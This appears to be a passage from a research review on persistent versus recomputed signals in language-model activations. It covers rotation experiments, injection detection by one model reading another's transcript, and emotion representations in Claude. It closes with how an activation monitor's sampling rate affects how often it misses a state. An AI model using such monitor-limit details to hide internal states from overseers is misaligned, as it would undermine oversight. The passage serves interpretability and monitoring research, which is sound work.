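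The consistent effect across distances is weak evidence of persistence. The experimenters always make the change at the last token of the same question and supply the signal themselves, so the test would work even if the injection had left no trace. A vector that makes Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to any question would also score well. Rewording the question so that "no" indicates an injection would reveal this. An ablation would be more informative about use, because it would show whether Gemma stops flagging a real injection once the slow signal is removed.

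Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that persistent states affected the original agent's actions. Gemma only read a transcript that Llama had already produced, and the researchers did not analyze Llama's activations.

### The static and changing parts of the residual stream

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, intervened in ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters while they generated text, mostly at a layer about 70% of the way through the network. Guda first separated out the direction that raises the predicted token's score, then the 12 directions along which prompts differ most, then the next 16. The remainder, which has more than 99% of the dimensions, splits into a static part (its average over the generated tokens) and a changing part (each token's deviation from that average).

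This split roughly separates slow signals from fast ones. Over 32 tokens, a signal with $\lambda = 0.99$ has 90% of its variance in the average, and one with $\lambda = 0.2$ has 5%. But the static part also includes any vector that is the same in every text. The static part accounted for 30% to 82% of the remainder's squared length, depending on the model, compared with about 3% expected over 32 tokens for unrelated vectors with a mean of zero.

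In one test, Guda replaced the remainder at each step with its value from the previous step. In all ten models, every output differed from the original by the second generated token. In two models, older values failed in the same way. The replacement left the static part almost intact, since that part hardly changes between steps, so the static part alone is not enough to reproduce the original output. This is unsurprising, because the outdated vector describes the previous token.

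Another test rotated chosen groups of directions. At every step, Guda applied one fixed random rotation within the group, which preserves the length of the activation but scrambles what each direction encodes. To find the changing directions, Guda applied PCA to the remainder's path over the generated tokens and took 64 components (10 for Mistral 7B). The prompts were 80 story openings, and the table gives the percentage of outputs in each category:

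| Directions rotated | Number | Equivalent response | Same kind, new content | Different kind of response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest differences between prompts | 12 | 1.7 | 49.9 | 42.3 | 6.1 |
| Next largest differences | 16 | 10.1 | 77.1 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Largest differences within the remainder | 33–51 | 12.2 | 72.3 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Changing part of the remainder | 64 (10 in one model) | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 92.3 |
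| Random | 12 | 67.2 | 29.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

"Failure" means repetitive, fragmentary or incoherent text. Rotating the changing directions caused failure in every case in six models and in 59% to 98% of cases in the other four. These figures exclude 44 cases where the text was already degenerate without intervention.

The random control has only 12 directions, compared with 64 for the changing part, and random directions also account for much less of the activation's variance. The number of directions alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Mistral 7B failed in most cases with only 10 rotated directions. A control with the same variance as the changing part would be a fairer comparison. The rotation may also have affected the static part. If it acted on the raw activations without first subtracting their average, it scrambled the static part's component along those 64 directions.

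Guda did not rotate or freeze the static part on its own, so the experiments don't show whether generation needs it. One test would be to remove the vector common to all texts, then swap the static parts of two responses, say one on botany and one on law. If the static part carries the topic, the botany text should drift towards law.

Guda rotated the directions along which prompts differ most, and this changed the kind of response in 42% of cases, for example from continuing a story to giving writing advice. The output first differed after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 5.6 for the next 16 directions. This is indirect evidence that the network uses a lasting condition, since the type of task lasts for a whole response. But Guda chose the directions for their differences between prompts and did not measure their timescales.

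### Why a single change may show nothing

A network can undo an intervention. At a single early layer, Guda rotated the directions that differ most between prompts, which turned the activation's component along them by about 102 degrees. By the next-to-last layer, the component had returned to within 2 degrees of its original direction in the seven models that do not use a mixture of experts (a design that sends each token through only some of the network). Part of this recovery may be dilution, because later layers lengthen the vector and an error of fixed size changes the angle of a longer vector less.

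Networks can restore slow states especially easily, because the evidence for them is spread over the whole text. If an analyst removes the topic at one token, the network can recover it at the next token from the earlier ones. To test whether the network uses a slow state, the analyst therefore has to change it at every token, and either at a late enough layer or at enough layers that the network can't restore it.

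Shrinking a component is also a weak test of whether the network uses it. At an early layer, Guda found that halving the remainder changed the next-token probabilities by only 0.05 nats (a unit for the difference between two distributions), while scrambling its directions and keeping its length changed them by 2.8. The models normalise activations before each layer processes them, which undoes much of a uniform reduction. Replacing a slow signal's value with one from another text avoids this problem.

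### Emotions and personas in conversations

An assistant's mood or persona could be a slow state that lasts through a conversation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic found 171 representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations follow the emotional tone of the conversation and influence the model's output. Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels emotions. The paper argues that emotion in biological systems also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, but that these representations do not.

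A representation that follows the tone of a conversation could be a lasting state, or the network could recompute it at every token. During an angry exchange, the frustration signal would stay high in either case. The causal result doesn't distinguish these cases either, because a recomputed signal can also influence the next word.

To distinguish the two, one could keep the text of a conversation fixed, raise the frustration signal along its writing direction during one message, and measure it in the messages that follow. The signal returns to its usual value as soon as the intervention stops if the network judges the tone from the text each time, but stays raised if later tokens use attention to read the earlier state. It has to be measured at a later layer than the intervention, because a change to the output of layer 12 at one token, for example, can reach later tokens only through attention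 in layer 13 and above. The text has to be fixed because a model steered towards frustration would otherwise write frustrated sentences and then respond to its own words.

A monitor's design depends on whether the network keeps the state at every token or recomputes it only where it is relevant. If the state persists at every token, one reading is enough. If the network recomputes it on, say, one token in ten, a monitor that reads one random token misses it 90% of the time, and one that reads 20 independent tokens misses it 12% of the time. The absence of a signal at one token is then weak evidence that the condition has ended. Cagnetta and Acevedo's small transformer wrote one long-lasting variable intermittently.

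If the network infers frustration from the visible conversation, another model could find the same evidence in the transcript, and deleting the angry messages should remove the state. But if a state persists in the activations when the text no longer shows it, only a monitor with access to the activations can detect it.

Gradual changes in persona are harder to detect because activations also drift with position. A monitor that compares the end of a conversation with its beginning may misclassify this drift as a change in persona. Comparing each reply with replies at the same position in ordinary conversations would reduce the problem.
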